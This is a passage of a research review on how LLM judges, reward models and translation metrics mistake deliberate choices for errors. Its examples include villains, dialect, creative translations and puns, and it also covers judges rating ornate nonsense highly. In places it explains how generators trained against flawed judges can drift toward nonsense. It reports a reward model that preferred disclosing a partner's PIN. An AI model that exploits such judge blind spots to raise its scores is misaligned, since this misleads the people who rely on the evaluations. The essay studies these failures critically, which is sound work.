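Later benchmarks test these checks more directly. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) covers both verifying each constraint and ranking several answers to one instruction. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave judges an instruction, a real model's answer and a single criterion, and asked whether the answer met it. On the 1,452 hard cases, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

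These cases are hard by design, since the set includes only criteria on which four strong judges had disagreed. The answer key is also imperfect. Two models, including o3, settled the disputed labels, which may favour o3, and human annotators agreed with only 85% of a sample of the benchmark's labels. But the gap between GPT-4o and the best judges is too large for such labelling errors to explain. The judges also differed on quantity limits, the type of criterion closest to counting typos, with o3-mini judging 88.6% of them correctly and GPT-4o 68.7%.

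Pan and colleagues also found that judges do better with one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it explained its reasoning on each criterion separately and 70.4% when it went through a whole checklist at once. For the traffic-light item, this would mean asking about each sentence separately. None of this work reports accuracy on requested mistakes specifically, and stronger models have appeared since.

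### Cruel characters and mistaken students

A user who asks a model to play a sadistic king wants cruelty, so a kind reply is an error. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains. LLM raters scored how well each performance fitted the character, and the average fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains. Yi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models worse at playing villains.

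The scores support that conclusion only if the raters themselves can accept villainy. Raters listed inconsistencies with the character and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the highest one and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. One unjustified complaint of the lowest severity costs 0.5 points, or 0.6 if the rater finds no other fault. The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59. If raters mistook one cruel remark per villain for a lapse, that alone could produce most of the decline.

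*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how often evaluators agree with people about which of two role-play replies is better. The 17 open reward models tested agreed with people on 47.2% to 70.6% of pairs, and GPT-5 agreed on 67.6%. On pairs that tested whether a reply stayed in character, none of these evaluators exceeded 70.4%. A reward model that Ding and colleagues trained on people's rankings of role-play replies reached 80.3% on those pairs and 88.3% overall. The paper reports results for seven skills but does not separate cruel or ignorant characters from others, so we can't tell from its figures whether evaluators penalise cruelty in particular.

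Some judges have trouble with an earlier step, identifying which character is speaking. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested evaluators on this using dialogue written by people. Human participants were right 90.8% of the time, and language models were less accurate. A judge that attributes an insult to the wrong character has no sound basis for deciding whether the insult is in character.

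Teachers and AI tutors practise diagnosing misconceptions on simulated students, so these students need to make mistakes. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that language models playing students tend to drop the assigned misconception at any sign of correction, which is a failure of the generator. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) grades simulated students by comparing their turns with those of real students, so a mistake can count in a simulator's favour. Its judge is GPT-5.4, which agreed best with human annotators on several labels, including whether a turn contains an error.

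*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) compared a GPT-5-mini judge with the human consensus on 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues and found that they differed on only three. In two of these, the judge credited the student with understanding when people thought the misconception remained. One student had applied the rule $\sqrt{a}\sqrt{b} = \sqrt{ab}$ to negative numbers, and the judge took an attempt to compare methods as evidence of understanding. The judge was assessing whether a student had overcome a misconception, which is a different question from whether a simulated student made the mistake its instructions called for.

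### Why dialect is not error

A request can also implicitly call for a departure from standard English. African American Language has its own grammar and pronunciation. For example, speakers can leave out "is" in "she is tired", but not at the end of "I know how tired she is". A sentence that follows these rules contains no mistake, even if it would lose marks in a test of mainstream English.

Mire and colleagues converted 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench into African American Language, using published rules for grammar and sound that speakers had helped to validate. All 17 reward models then agreed less often with the original human preferences, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. Some of the changed verdicts could do harm. For example, one model preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream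 English, but preferred the reply that gave the number when the question was in African American Language.

Mire and colleagues tested replies in both dialects against prompts in both dialects and found that the models preferred mainstream replies even when the prompt was in African American Language. The effect size, which is the average score gap in standard deviations, ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 under mainstream prompts, averaging 0.62, and from 0.34 to 0.85 under prompts in African American Language, averaging 0.57. The prompt's dialect had little effect on the preference, and all 17 models favored mainstream replies on average in both conditions.

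Part of this preference may come from the automatic conversion. Validators rated the naturalness of the sound-based rewriting at only 3.01 out of 5, and one converted reply contains "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model could easily treat as a typo. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American Language, and two showed no clear preference. But those texts came mostly from Twitter and had no prompts, so the results don't show how a model scores replies to users.

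A prompt in a dialect can make a reply in that dialect appropriate, much as a question in French usually calls for an answer in French. The inference is weaker for dialects, though, because their speakers often expect the mainstream variety from institutions and may want it from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Replying in the dialect is more clearly appropriate when the user wants more text in their own voice. If someone drafts half a message to a cousin in African American Language and asks for the rest, switching to mainstream English would be an error.

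### Short answers and insiders' terms

The setting of a conversation can also make an unpolished answer appropriate. *What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators on 100 excerpts from research interviews, using eight measures such as clarity, relevance and specificity. GPT-5.4 agreed with the typical human rating about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers then examined the five largest disagreements on each measure, 40 in all.

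In 10 of the 40, the participant had given a short reply such as "mm-hmm" or "No. Not really", and the judge rated it lower than people did on most measures. Such a reply can be a good answer to a yes-or-no question. In 19 of the 40, participants used terms specific to their culture or situation without explaining them, as when Marines spoke of "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). Ivey and colleagues do not say whether the judge rated these replies too low or too high, so this is evidence that the judge is unreliable, not that it wrongly penalizes them. They also don't say how common short replies and insiders' terms were in the other excerpts, so it is hard to tell how much either raises the risk of a bad rating.

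Marking such answers down for being unclear would also not serve the interviewer's purpose. Across 16,940 responses, clarity did not help predict whether a response contributed to a study's findings, while relevance to the research question was by far the strongest predictor.

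## Creative choices marked as errors in literary translation

Literary translators depart from the source on purpose, often several times on a page, and their only instruction is the general one to make the text work in another language. Translation is still an unusually clean test of whether an evaluator can tell deliberate choices from mistakes, because the evaluator has the source, several translations of the same passage can be compared, and a professional can mark which departures in each are solutions and which are errors.

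*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) ran this test on six texts of about 150 words each: a poem, a literary short story and a thriller in English, and the same three genres in Russian. Four experienced literary translators worked on the texts. The English ones went into Dutch and Catalan, and the Russian ones into Dutch. Each text had a human translation, a GPT-4o translation and a post-edited version, in which a translator corrected GPT-4o's output, in each target language, for 27 versions in all.

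### Creative shifts and the creativity index

A *unit of creative potential* is a point in the source text that a translator cannot translate routinely, such as a metaphor, an idiom or a colloquial phrase. A *creative shift* is a solution that departs from the form or wording of the source at such a point. A *reproduction* keeps the same idea or image, or uses an existing equivalent in the target language.

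In one of the texts, a character called Sally "had emerged from her book". The machine version used the Catalan for "had come out", and the post-edited version used the Catalan for "had emerged". Both are reproductions. The human translator wrote "havia aixecat el cap" ("had lifted the head"), which is a creative shift because it changes the image and makes the movement explicit.

A new solution can also be wrong. The professionals therefore marked errors separately, weighted them by severity, and could award "Kudos" to an especially good solution. The *creativity index* combines all of this:

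$$CI = \left(\frac{\text{creative shifts}}{\text{units of creative potential}} - \frac{\text{error points} - \text{Kudos}}{\text{words in the source}}\right) \times 100$$

In an invented passage of 150 words with 20 units of creative potential, a translator who makes 9 shifts, with 6 error points and 3 Kudos, gets an index of $(9/20 - 3/150) \times 100 = 43$. A cautious translation with 2 shifts and no errors or Kudos gets 10. A translation with 4 shifts and 45 error points gets −10. If an evaluator mistakes one of the first translator's 9 shifts for a reproduction containing a major error, worth 5 points, the index drops from 43 to about 35.

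Based on the professionals' marks, the human versions ranked first in every language pair and the machine versions last. From English into Dutch, for example, the averages were 62.2 for human, 28.9 for post-edited and −15.9 for machine translation.

### What GPT-5.2 marked as errors

Gerrits and colleagues gave the same versions to GPT-5.2 and asked it to mark errors. Their counts for the individual texts add up to these totals:

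| Version | Errors marked by professionals | Errors marked by GPT-5.2 | Errors marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 49 | 104 | 14 |
| Post-edited | 80 | 110 | 29 |
| Machine | 157 | 109 | 48 |

The professionals marked three times as many errors in the machine translations as in the human ones, while GPT-5.2 marked about the same number in each. In the human translations, 90 of GPT-5.2's 104 marks matched nothing the professional had marked.

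Of the 38 solutions that earned Kudos, GPT-5.2 marked 15 as errors, 7 of them major. One was a Dutch rendering of "inwardly assenting" as "tacitly had to agree". It marked 9 of 15 as errors from English into Dutch, 5 of 10 from English into Catalan, and 1 of 13 from Russian. Gerrits and colleagues do not report how many ordinary creative shifts GPT-5.2 marked as errors, so the overall rate of false penalties could be higher or lower than 15 in 38.

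GPT-5.2 classed 255 of its 325 marks as errors of accuracy, and 182 of those matched none of the professionals' marks. It also missed 88 of the 111 errors of style that the professionals found. This suggests that it tended to treat distance from the source as inaccuracy and to overlook awkward wording. The prompt may have contributed, since it describes the task as checking machine translation quality, lists faults such as omission and mistranslation, and never mentions that the text is literature.

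In a separate task, GPT-5.2 received the units of creative potential in advance, along with definitions, and only had to label each solution. It agreed with the human labels on 63.6% of 564 solutions, but answering "reproduction" every time would have scored 62.4%. It recognised 90 of the 204 creative shifts. It counted almost the same number of shifts in the human, post-edited and machine versions (55, 56 and 54), whereas the human annotators counted 103, 66 and 35. Without the list of units it would have done worse, since in trials it marked nearly every sentence as a unit of creative potential. The creativity index computed from its marks correlated at only 0.16 with the index from human marks, which is indistinguishable from zero with 27 versions.

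This is a small study, and its human standard has weak points. Only one professional marked the errors in each version, and the four annotators had also produced the translations. Nobody marked their own version, but in eight of nine cases the person who marked the machine version had already translated that passage from scratch and may have been stricter with a different solution. Doctoral students who were also translators, not the four professionals, labelled the creative shifts. The translators gave most of their Kudos to each other's work, perhaps partly out of collegiality. And since OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the judge may have favoured a model from the same company. These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain, but it is harder to explain through them why the judge found equal numbers of errors in versions of such different quality.

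### What translation metrics compare

Researchers usually score translations with automatic metrics, which are cheaper than hiring professionals. BLEU counts the short sequences of words that a translation shares with a reference translation, chrF does the same with characters, and TER counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. If the reference has "had lifted her head" and the translation has "had looked up", BLEU matches only the word "had". BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET use neural networks to compare meaning, and BLEURT and COMET were trained on human ratings of translations. COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET, needs only the source and the translation.

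Gerrits and colleagues tested nine metrics. Seven needed a reference, for which the study used the human translation, so they could compare only the post-edited and machine versions. BLEURT correlated best with the professionals' error marks, at 0.39. BLEU and chrF correlated best with creative shifts, at 0.2, and four metrics correlated negatively with them. The professionals rated post-editing above machine translation in all three language pairs, but COMET, BLEURT and COMETKiwi scored the machine version higher in two of the three.

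Genre seemed to affect the evaluations. The professionals marked the fewest errors in the poems (84, compared with 93 in the short stories and 107 in the thrillers), while GPT-5.2 marked the most there (137, compared with 95 and 93). The metrics also tracked creativity better in thrillers than in poems, and Gerrits and colleagues suggest that metrics work best where translators need the least creativity.

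However, each of these patterns depends heavily on one text. Nearly half of GPT-5.2's marks on poetry (66 of 137) fell on the three Dutch translations of 97 words of a single Russian poem. Among the thrillers, the Catalan versions have the fewest creative shifts and by far the lowest metric scores, which is enough to produce much of the correlation. Their BLEU scores are 0.4 and 0.5, while the other Catalan texts score roughly 15 to 30, and a technical fault seems a likelier cause than anything about thrillers.

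### Idioms and puns

Idioms isolate evaluators' preference for closeness to the source, because a literal translation of an idiom is usually wrong. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) paired literal and idiomatic translations of 163 English sentences across nine languages. For example, they paired a word-for-word French translation of "when pigs fly" with the equivalent French idiom, "quand les poules auront des dents" ("when hens have teeth"). Most of the eleven metrics and ten language models they tested gave higher scores to the literal versions. Only the two larger MetricX-24 models and Gemma 4 31B consistently scored the idiomatic versions higher.

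In the scheme that Gerrits and colleagues use, an established equivalent such as the hens' teeth counts as a reproduction, so the preference for literal wording affects even non-literal translations that require no invention. Marmonier and colleagues found less of this preference in larger and newer models, so part of the problem may fade.

A pun has no ready equivalent, and the translator has to build a new one. The English joke "A skier retired because he was going downhill" becomes, in one French version, a skier who could no longer "remonter la pente", which means both to climb back up a slope and to recover from hardship. Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026), in *Puns Lost in Translation*, compared such professional versions with literal machine translations of the same puns. The literal ones sometimes work by luck, when the pun happens to exist in both languages. Four language models judged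 whether each version contained wordplay and whether it was a good translation:

| Judge | Literal versions said to contain wordplay | Professional versions rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 37% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 3% |

The judges credited flat sentences with jokes that French readers could not find, and they also rejected more than half of the professional solutions. The professional versions score 100% by assumption, since they served as the standard, but a judge that rejects most of them is not applying that standard. Ermakova and colleagues suggest that a model may credit the French with a missing joke because it detects a pun in the English, or because the prompt asks about wordplay.

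The metrics hardly separated the professional translations from the literal ones. xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors, scored the professional translations 76.85 and the literal ones 76.45. COMETKiwi scored them 50.40 and 50.30. BLEURT separated them better, with scores of 58.06 and 54.04.

Ermakova and colleagues propose a simpler check. Annotators list the French words that carry the double meaning in existing human translations of a pun, and a new translation passes if it contains one of them. Across twelve sets of translations, the share that passed had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the share that people judged successful, although nine of these sets are blends of the same professional and literal translations. But only 59.9% of the professional translations passed, even though all of them counted as successes. A translator who finds a new pun uses words not on the list,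 so the most inventive solutions are the most likely to fail.

### Film lines that people quote

*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) uses 71 lines from five Soviet comedies. Fans chose the lines in an earlier poll, and Russian speakers still quote them as memes. One is a mock-menacing rhymed couplet spoken by a man playing the wolf in a children's show. Claude Opus 5.5 translated it accurately but without rhyme. When given a short explanation of why the line is funny, the model rhymed "gruff" with "I know my stuff".

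GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the films under six conditions, ranging from no help to a full set of approved translations, and one of the researchers scored the results. Three neural metrics, applied to the quoted lines alone, ranked the conditions in roughly the opposite order to the human ranking, with average correlations from −0.09 to −0.67. They tended to rank the unaided translations near the top and those made with the explanations near the bottom, because the explanations led the models away from the source wording.

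A language model that judged whole films did no better, at −0.21 and −0.32, even with instructions not to penalise creative departures that keep the artistic effect. A few dozen lines may get lost among thousands of ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.80 and 0.73 when it judged only the quoted lines and had an approved explanation and translation of each. The same person approved the explanations and did the human scoring, so these figures measure how well a judge can apply one expert's reading.

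Two lines in *The Diamond Arm* are funny because the Russian is ungrammatical. The approved translations are "'Twasn't my fault!" and "I ain't doing no such thing!", so translating the lines into standard English is an error. The human scorer and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both counted it as a major fault, while GPT-5-mini, given the same explanations, treated it as minor at most.

### What readers preferred

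Professionals might value invention more than ordinary readers do. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LAIT, a dataset of readers' judgments. Fifteen avid readers compared published English translations of French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine versions from a system of agents that translated, reviewed and revised each passage. Each reader read the openings of two novels, about 8,000 words each, in both versions, and reread them a day later in passages of about 300 words.

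Readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 passage comparisons (68%). They also chose it for 19 of 30 whole excerpts, but that lead could be due to chance. The machine translations scored higher on every metric. On COMETKiwi, for instance, they scored 0.760 and the human translations scored 0.722, and COMETKiwi scores had a correlation of −0.32 with the readers' choices.

Disagreement among readers limits what any metric could achieve. Two readers of the same passage picked the same version only 64% of the time, and readers of one novel preferred the machine version in 88% of comparisons. But this noise should pull a correlation towards zero, not make it negative. Prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain the human translations' lead, since readers identified the machine version in only 17 of 30 pairs, about as many as they would by guessing.

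These readers never saw the source, so they could have preferred a graceful mistranslation. Their choices therefore provide little evidence about creative shifts as such, but they do show that staying close to the source can make a translation less natural in ways readers notice. In one novel, the machine translation was "his legs refuse obedience", while the human translator wrote of legs that "won't do what they're told to". A reader found the second far easier and more natural. In a small follow-up with translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, five readers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages.

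### Questions written with translators

If general metrics reward the wrong qualities, one remedy is to ask specific questions about literary translation. In *LITRANSPROQA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 45 questions from textbooks, research and interviews with translators. The questions cover topics such as literary devices, cultural context and the author's voice. Seven professional literary translators rated each question's importance out of 5. The researchers dropped questions that averaged below 4 and those that a language model answered the same way more than about 90% of the time, which left 25. In the resulting metric, LiTransProQA, a language model answers each question about a translation with yes (1 point), maybe (0.5) or no (0), and the translators' ratings serve as weights.

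The metric beat older ones in its original tests. On one dataset, it scored the best human translation above the output of four leading systems in 41.4% of cases, compared with 26.7% for the best earlier metric and 45.3% for trained students. It still failed to put the human version first in most cases. Zhang and colleagues cite a figure of nearly 90% for professional translators.

LiTransProQA did less well in later tests. In the study by Gerrits and colleagues, it ranked the human versions first in only one of three language pairs. Most of the gap in Catalan comes from the thriller, whose human version scored 1.0 when most texts scored around 20. But even with a top score for the thriller, the Catalan human versions would have been slightly behind the post-edited ones. A more general problem is that many versions reach the top of the scale. Eight of the 27 got exactly 22.6, the highest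 score in the table, which probably means a yes to every question. One of the eight was a machine-translated short story in which the professional had marked 25 errors.

The same thing happened on LAIT, where the machine versions averaged 0.996 out of 1 and the human ones 0.920. Ferstler and colleagues had used a modified LiTransProQA to review the machine drafts and send weak ones back for revision. That could explain much of the machine versions' lead on this metric, but not why COMETKiwi and MetricX, which played no part in the revisions, also scored them higher. Yes-or-no questions are good at catching a translation that lacks something, but they are less suited to ranking two that both seem to have everything, which is often the case when one is creative and the other merely competent.

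### Whose intention counts

A translated phrase reflects choices by both the author and the translator. Here, the author wrote "emerged" and the translator replaced it. Every creative shift would be a fault if the author's wording were decisive, while relying on the translator's purpose would let a confident misreading count as a success. Gerrits and colleagues instead had another translator read the source and the translation together and judge whether the solution worked. This leaves open the philosophical question of whether a maker's intention decides what a work means.

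The meaning of a film line also depends on how its audience uses it. Russian speakers say "vague doubts torment me" about a shaky business deal because everyone knows the film, and the scriptwriters could not have planned that use. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave their judge explanations that cover both a line's role in the film and how people use it today, so a translation that suits the original scene perfectly could still lose marks.

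A creative shift can still be a bad translation. GPT-5.2 translated a scornful "Culinarian!" as "You helpless oaf!", and the human scorer counted the lost sarcasm as a major error. The creativity index handles such cases poorly. In the invented passage above, a creative shift adds 5 points and a major error subtracts 3.3, so a shift that is also a major error still raises the score.

An evaluator that flags a creative departure may also be right. Gerrits and colleagues list a Catalan conversion of "thirteen feet and two inches" to "quatre metres i deu centímetres" (4.10 metres) among the cultural adaptations that GPT-5.2 wrongly marked as errors, but the correct figure is 4.01 metres. Only one professional checked each version, so some of the other errors that only GPT-5.2 marked may be real mistakes the professional missed. GPT-5.2 was wrong, however, to mark the Dutch translator's "eerste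 verdieping" (literally "first floor") as an error for the American "second floor". The Dutch start counting one storey up, so the machine translation that GPT-5.2 accepted, "tweede verdieping", is one floor too high.

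## Nonsense rated as good literature

GPT-5.2 marked many of the translators' best solutions as errors, but the series of OpenAI models it belongs to seems to have the opposite weakness as well. These models can give high marks to meaningless sentences when asked to rate a passage for literary quality without a source text. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, published a first experiment on this in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and had extended the tests to GPT-5.4 by March 2026.

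### A man, a street and a surveillance camera

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, describes how Heilig tested the models. He began with a deliberately flat scene in three short sentences: a man walks down a street, it is raining, and he sees a surveillance camera. He then rewrote it in increasingly far-fetched ways, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked the models to rate each version out of ten for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times.

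One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". The first word is German for "twilight of the gods", and a cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, so it is hard to see how anything could bleed through one. The models rated it highly. They consistently scored nonsense higher, even when using reasoning features that make them work through a question before answering.

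The report doesn't give average scores or the number of runs, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. A gain of half a point would matter much less than a gain of five. OpenAI has also released newer models since.

Some of the rise in scores is probably justified. The opening scene is dull, and most readers would give a higher mark to "Rain pooled under the streetlight, and the camera followed him home." Scores should rise over the first few steps away from the plain version, then fall once the text stops making sense. The high scores for the versions furthest from the plain one look undeserved.

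Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. This sometimes raised the models' ratings and sometimes lowered them. So the effect extends beyond fiction, where a model might treat any wording as acceptable, but it isn't a simple bonus for fancy words.

After the first experiment, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this to mean that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognise them. That is possible, but the phrases might also have reached the training data through his own article, without intervention. Or the label may just be a charitable description of very strange prose, in which case the model was repeating the original mistake. Testing new phrases of the same kind would help to separate these explanations, since a model that had only learned the published ones would not recognise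 them. Whichever explanation is right, the published phrases are no longer a fair test of later models.

### Style as evidence of purpose

The most likely reason a judge would reward such sentences is that it takes the surface features of literary style as evidence that somebody wrote the passage with a purpose. This inference is sensible for published writing, because few people write dense, strange imagery by accident, and those who publish it have usually worked at it.

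Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 passages are skilled, and that unusual imagery fills half of the skilled passages and 2% of the others. That makes 50 skilled and 18 unskilled passages with the imagery, so a passage with it has a 74% chance of being skilled. Now suppose that a generator learns to put the same imagery into all 900 unskilled passages. Only 50 of the 950 passages with the imagery are then skilled, or about 5%, compared with 10% of all passages. The imagery has become evidence against skill, but a judge trained on the older mixture will still treat it as a sign of skill.

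This is conjecture, because Heilig measured ratings, which don't show why a model gave them. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) provides the best indirect evidence. Moëll read the reasoning that the model DeepSeek R1 produced while rating 30 real texts, from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts, and sums up the model's stated theory of quality as "intentionality over correctness". Competent news writing got about 6 out of 10, while literary prose that took risks got 9 or 10, with praise for its control and precision.

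That theory would make a judge vulnerable to Heilig's sentences. But every text in the set was a real piece of writing, so the study can't show how the model would treat a passage that only looked deliberate.

A second experiment by Moëll partly cuts against the idea that vocabulary is what impresses these judges. He damaged five famous passages in different ways and had DeepSeek R1 rate them again:

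| Change to the passage | Average loss, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Generic voice | 2.3 |
| Simpler structure | 2.8 |
| All the changes combined | 5.6 |

Removing the unusual words lowered the score by only 0.41 points, which suggests that they were not the main reason for the high marks. However, taking rare words out of a good passage is a different test from adding them to a bad one. Heilig's extreme versions also change more than vocabulary, because they break the syntax into fragments and replace the flat narrator with a feverish one. The judge may also have recognised the simplified text. It named the author or the work for four of the five literary texts in the original set, and *Mrs Dalloway* is probably still recognisable in simpler words.

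Moëll's results also give a reason to distrust the stated theory. The model praised vocabulary in its reasoning, but its ratings hardly changed when the vocabulary got worse. It may likewise praise intention without being able to detect it.

### What happens if models train on these verdicts

Developers increasingly use models to judge one another's output, and Heilig's larger worry is that training could pass a preference for nonsense from one version to the next. When GPT-5 came out, he argued that it already wrote such nonsense because its training had favoured prose that other language models rate highly.

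The worry is reasonable because selection can make rare nonsense common. Suppose 5% of a generator's drafts are ornate nonsense and the judge always ranks these first. If training rewards the top-ranked of 16 drafts, the winner will be nonsense whenever the batch contains any, which happens $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%, of the time. Image generators developed a similar problem when researchers trained them with reward models that overlooked deformities.

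Heilig found the effect in successive versions, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It could have persisted because each model learned from judges with the same weakness, because the versions shared much of their training text, or because human raters had rewarded ornate prose at some earlier stage. Telling these explanations apart would require training two copies of one generator, one against a judge that rates nonsense highly and one against a judge that doesn't, and comparing what they write.

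### How LLM judges score ordinary stories

Judges might fail on Heilig's bizarre sentences and still be reliable on normal fiction. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested this with 100 stories by people, from a public collection called WritingPrompts, and 100 by five language models. Human readers and an LLM judge rated each story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who had written it. Three of the qualities show the pattern:

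| | Creativity | Surprise | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, human stories | 3.16 | 3.20 | 3.17 |
| Readers, AI stories | 3.27 | 3.07 | 3.54 |
| Judge, human stories | 4.90 | 4.77 | 4.86 |
| Judge, AI stories | 5.00 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Rank correlation between judge and readers, human stories | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity. Readers also scored the AI stories slightly higher on ten of the eleven qualities, but only two of those differences (elaboration and authenticity) were statistically significant. So the judge favored the same stories as the readers but lacked their ability to find fault.

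The last row is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of stories and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Without ties, 0.23 would mean agreement on about 62% of pairs. But there must have been many ties, because an average of 4.90 means the judge took off only about ten points in total across 100 human stories, which leaves little room to rank them. A judge made to choose between two stories might do better. The judge's ratings for surprise contained almost no information about what surprised readers.

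Tutone and colleagues also found that readers' creativity ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with elaboration and did not correlate with surprise. A judge that treats detail as creativity should tend to overrate overloaded sentences.

One of their findings, however, suggests that this judge might have marked Heilig's nonsense down. The judge gave lower marks, on all eleven qualities, to stories that were harder for it to predict, and Heilig's nonsense is presumably very hard to predict. But the pattern could also come from the AI stories, which are probably easy for a language model to predict and which the judge rated almost perfect. Nobody seems to have given the same judge both Heilig's nonsense and these stories.

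### Nonsense that poets intended

Some nonsense is deliberate, so a judge that penalized all of it would wrongly mark down writers like Lewis Carroll. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) studied how readers respond to nonsense verse in Czech, which has a strong tradition of it.

One study used poems by three nonsense poets and a group of contemporary poets, cutting each poem at a natural break. GPT-4.5 then wrote the next stanza from only the opening and a one-line instruction. This gave 16 pairs, each with the poet's own next stanza and GPT-4.5's. The 126 readers, mostly students and acquaintances of the researchers, never saw both stanzas in a pair. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each stanza, and rated how much they liked it and how playful, imaginative, meaningful and serious it was.

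Readers could not tell whether a human or AI had written a stanza. They were right 45.8% of the time, and a background in poetry didn't help. On average, they rated the AI stanzas at least as highly as the human ones, but they rated a stanza lower when they believed AI had written it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested this bias in both people and language models.

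However, the model's stanzas did not always suit the poems they continued. One original, by the poet T. R. Field, is a prayer to a god who lives in the sewers, written almost entirely in invented words that sound Slavic. GPT-4.5 dropped the prayer and used many real Slovak words, which added meaning where the poem needed a particular kind of nonsense. A reader who saw only the new stanza could not have noticed this mismatch.

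Field's poem also shows what a good judge might look for. Its invented words keep to Slavic roots, it has the tone of a sermon, and its vocabulary recurs in his other writing. Emanuel Frynta, another of the three, uses a strict rhyme scheme, and the third, Josef Kainar, borrows the sounds of nursery rhymes. Their nonsense follows rules, and the way its parts fit together is evidence of purpose. Heilig designed his extreme sentences so that the words have little in common beyond sounding important. A judge could in principle learn this difference, but it would usually need more than one stanza to see it.

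### Are human readers any harder to fool?

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, accepts that Heilig's effect can bypass a model's judgment. But he told AFP he was not convinced that the effect is "so very different" in people. He expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots.

The Czech study slightly supports his view, since readers could not tell poets' stanzas from machine-written ones, but it doesn't show that they would rate meaningless prose as excellent. Neither does an experiment described by Darth Sahara (2026) in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, a report on a Russian technology site. The 1,682 participants found stories by ChatGPT better and more engaging than stories by people, but that preference isn't a mistake if ChatGPT's stories were good.

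The Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", chosen from 7,806 entries. In *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* (2026), Lincoln Michel called some of the story's sentences word salad and asked how the judges could have praised its "lyrical precision". Others alleged that an AI had written it. The foundation behind the prize examined drafts, notes and timestamped documents and concluded that no AI was involved, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). The chair of the judges, Louise Doughty, called the story original, poetic and deeply moving.

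So a person wrote those metaphors, and experienced readers disagree about whether they work. If Michel is right, human judges too reward incoherent imagery, as Shevlin suspects. But if Doughty is right, Michel mistook a deliberate effect for an error. We can't tell who is right, because there is no agreed answer about the story to check either reading against.

Even if people are just as easy to fool as models, they disagree with one another, so a bad sentence that impresses one judge may annoy the next. Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake every time, so anyone who discovers it can use it again. Shevlin himself says that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation", and gives the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

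His question about people is testable. Heilig's series changes style and sense together, so a better test would vary them separately:

| | Makes sense | Makes no sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The man walked home in the rain. | The rain walked home in the man. |
| Ornate | Neon bled into the puddles, and the camera watched him limp home. | Puddles limped into the camera's blood, and home watched the neon him. |

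A judge that responds to meaning should prefer the left-hand sentence in both rows. If Heilig's explanation is right, a GPT model will prefer it in the plain row but show no preference, or the opposite one, in the ornate row. Researchers could then ask people, including editors and poets as well as casual readers, to rate many such sets using the same question and ten-point scale. Shevlin would be right if people's preference for sense weakened in the ornate row about as much as the model's did.

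It would also help to ask everyone what each passage describes. If several readers independently gave the same account of a supposedly meaningless sentence, it had more meaning than the tester thought, and a high rating for it might not be a mistake.

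## How author labels change verdicts on the same text

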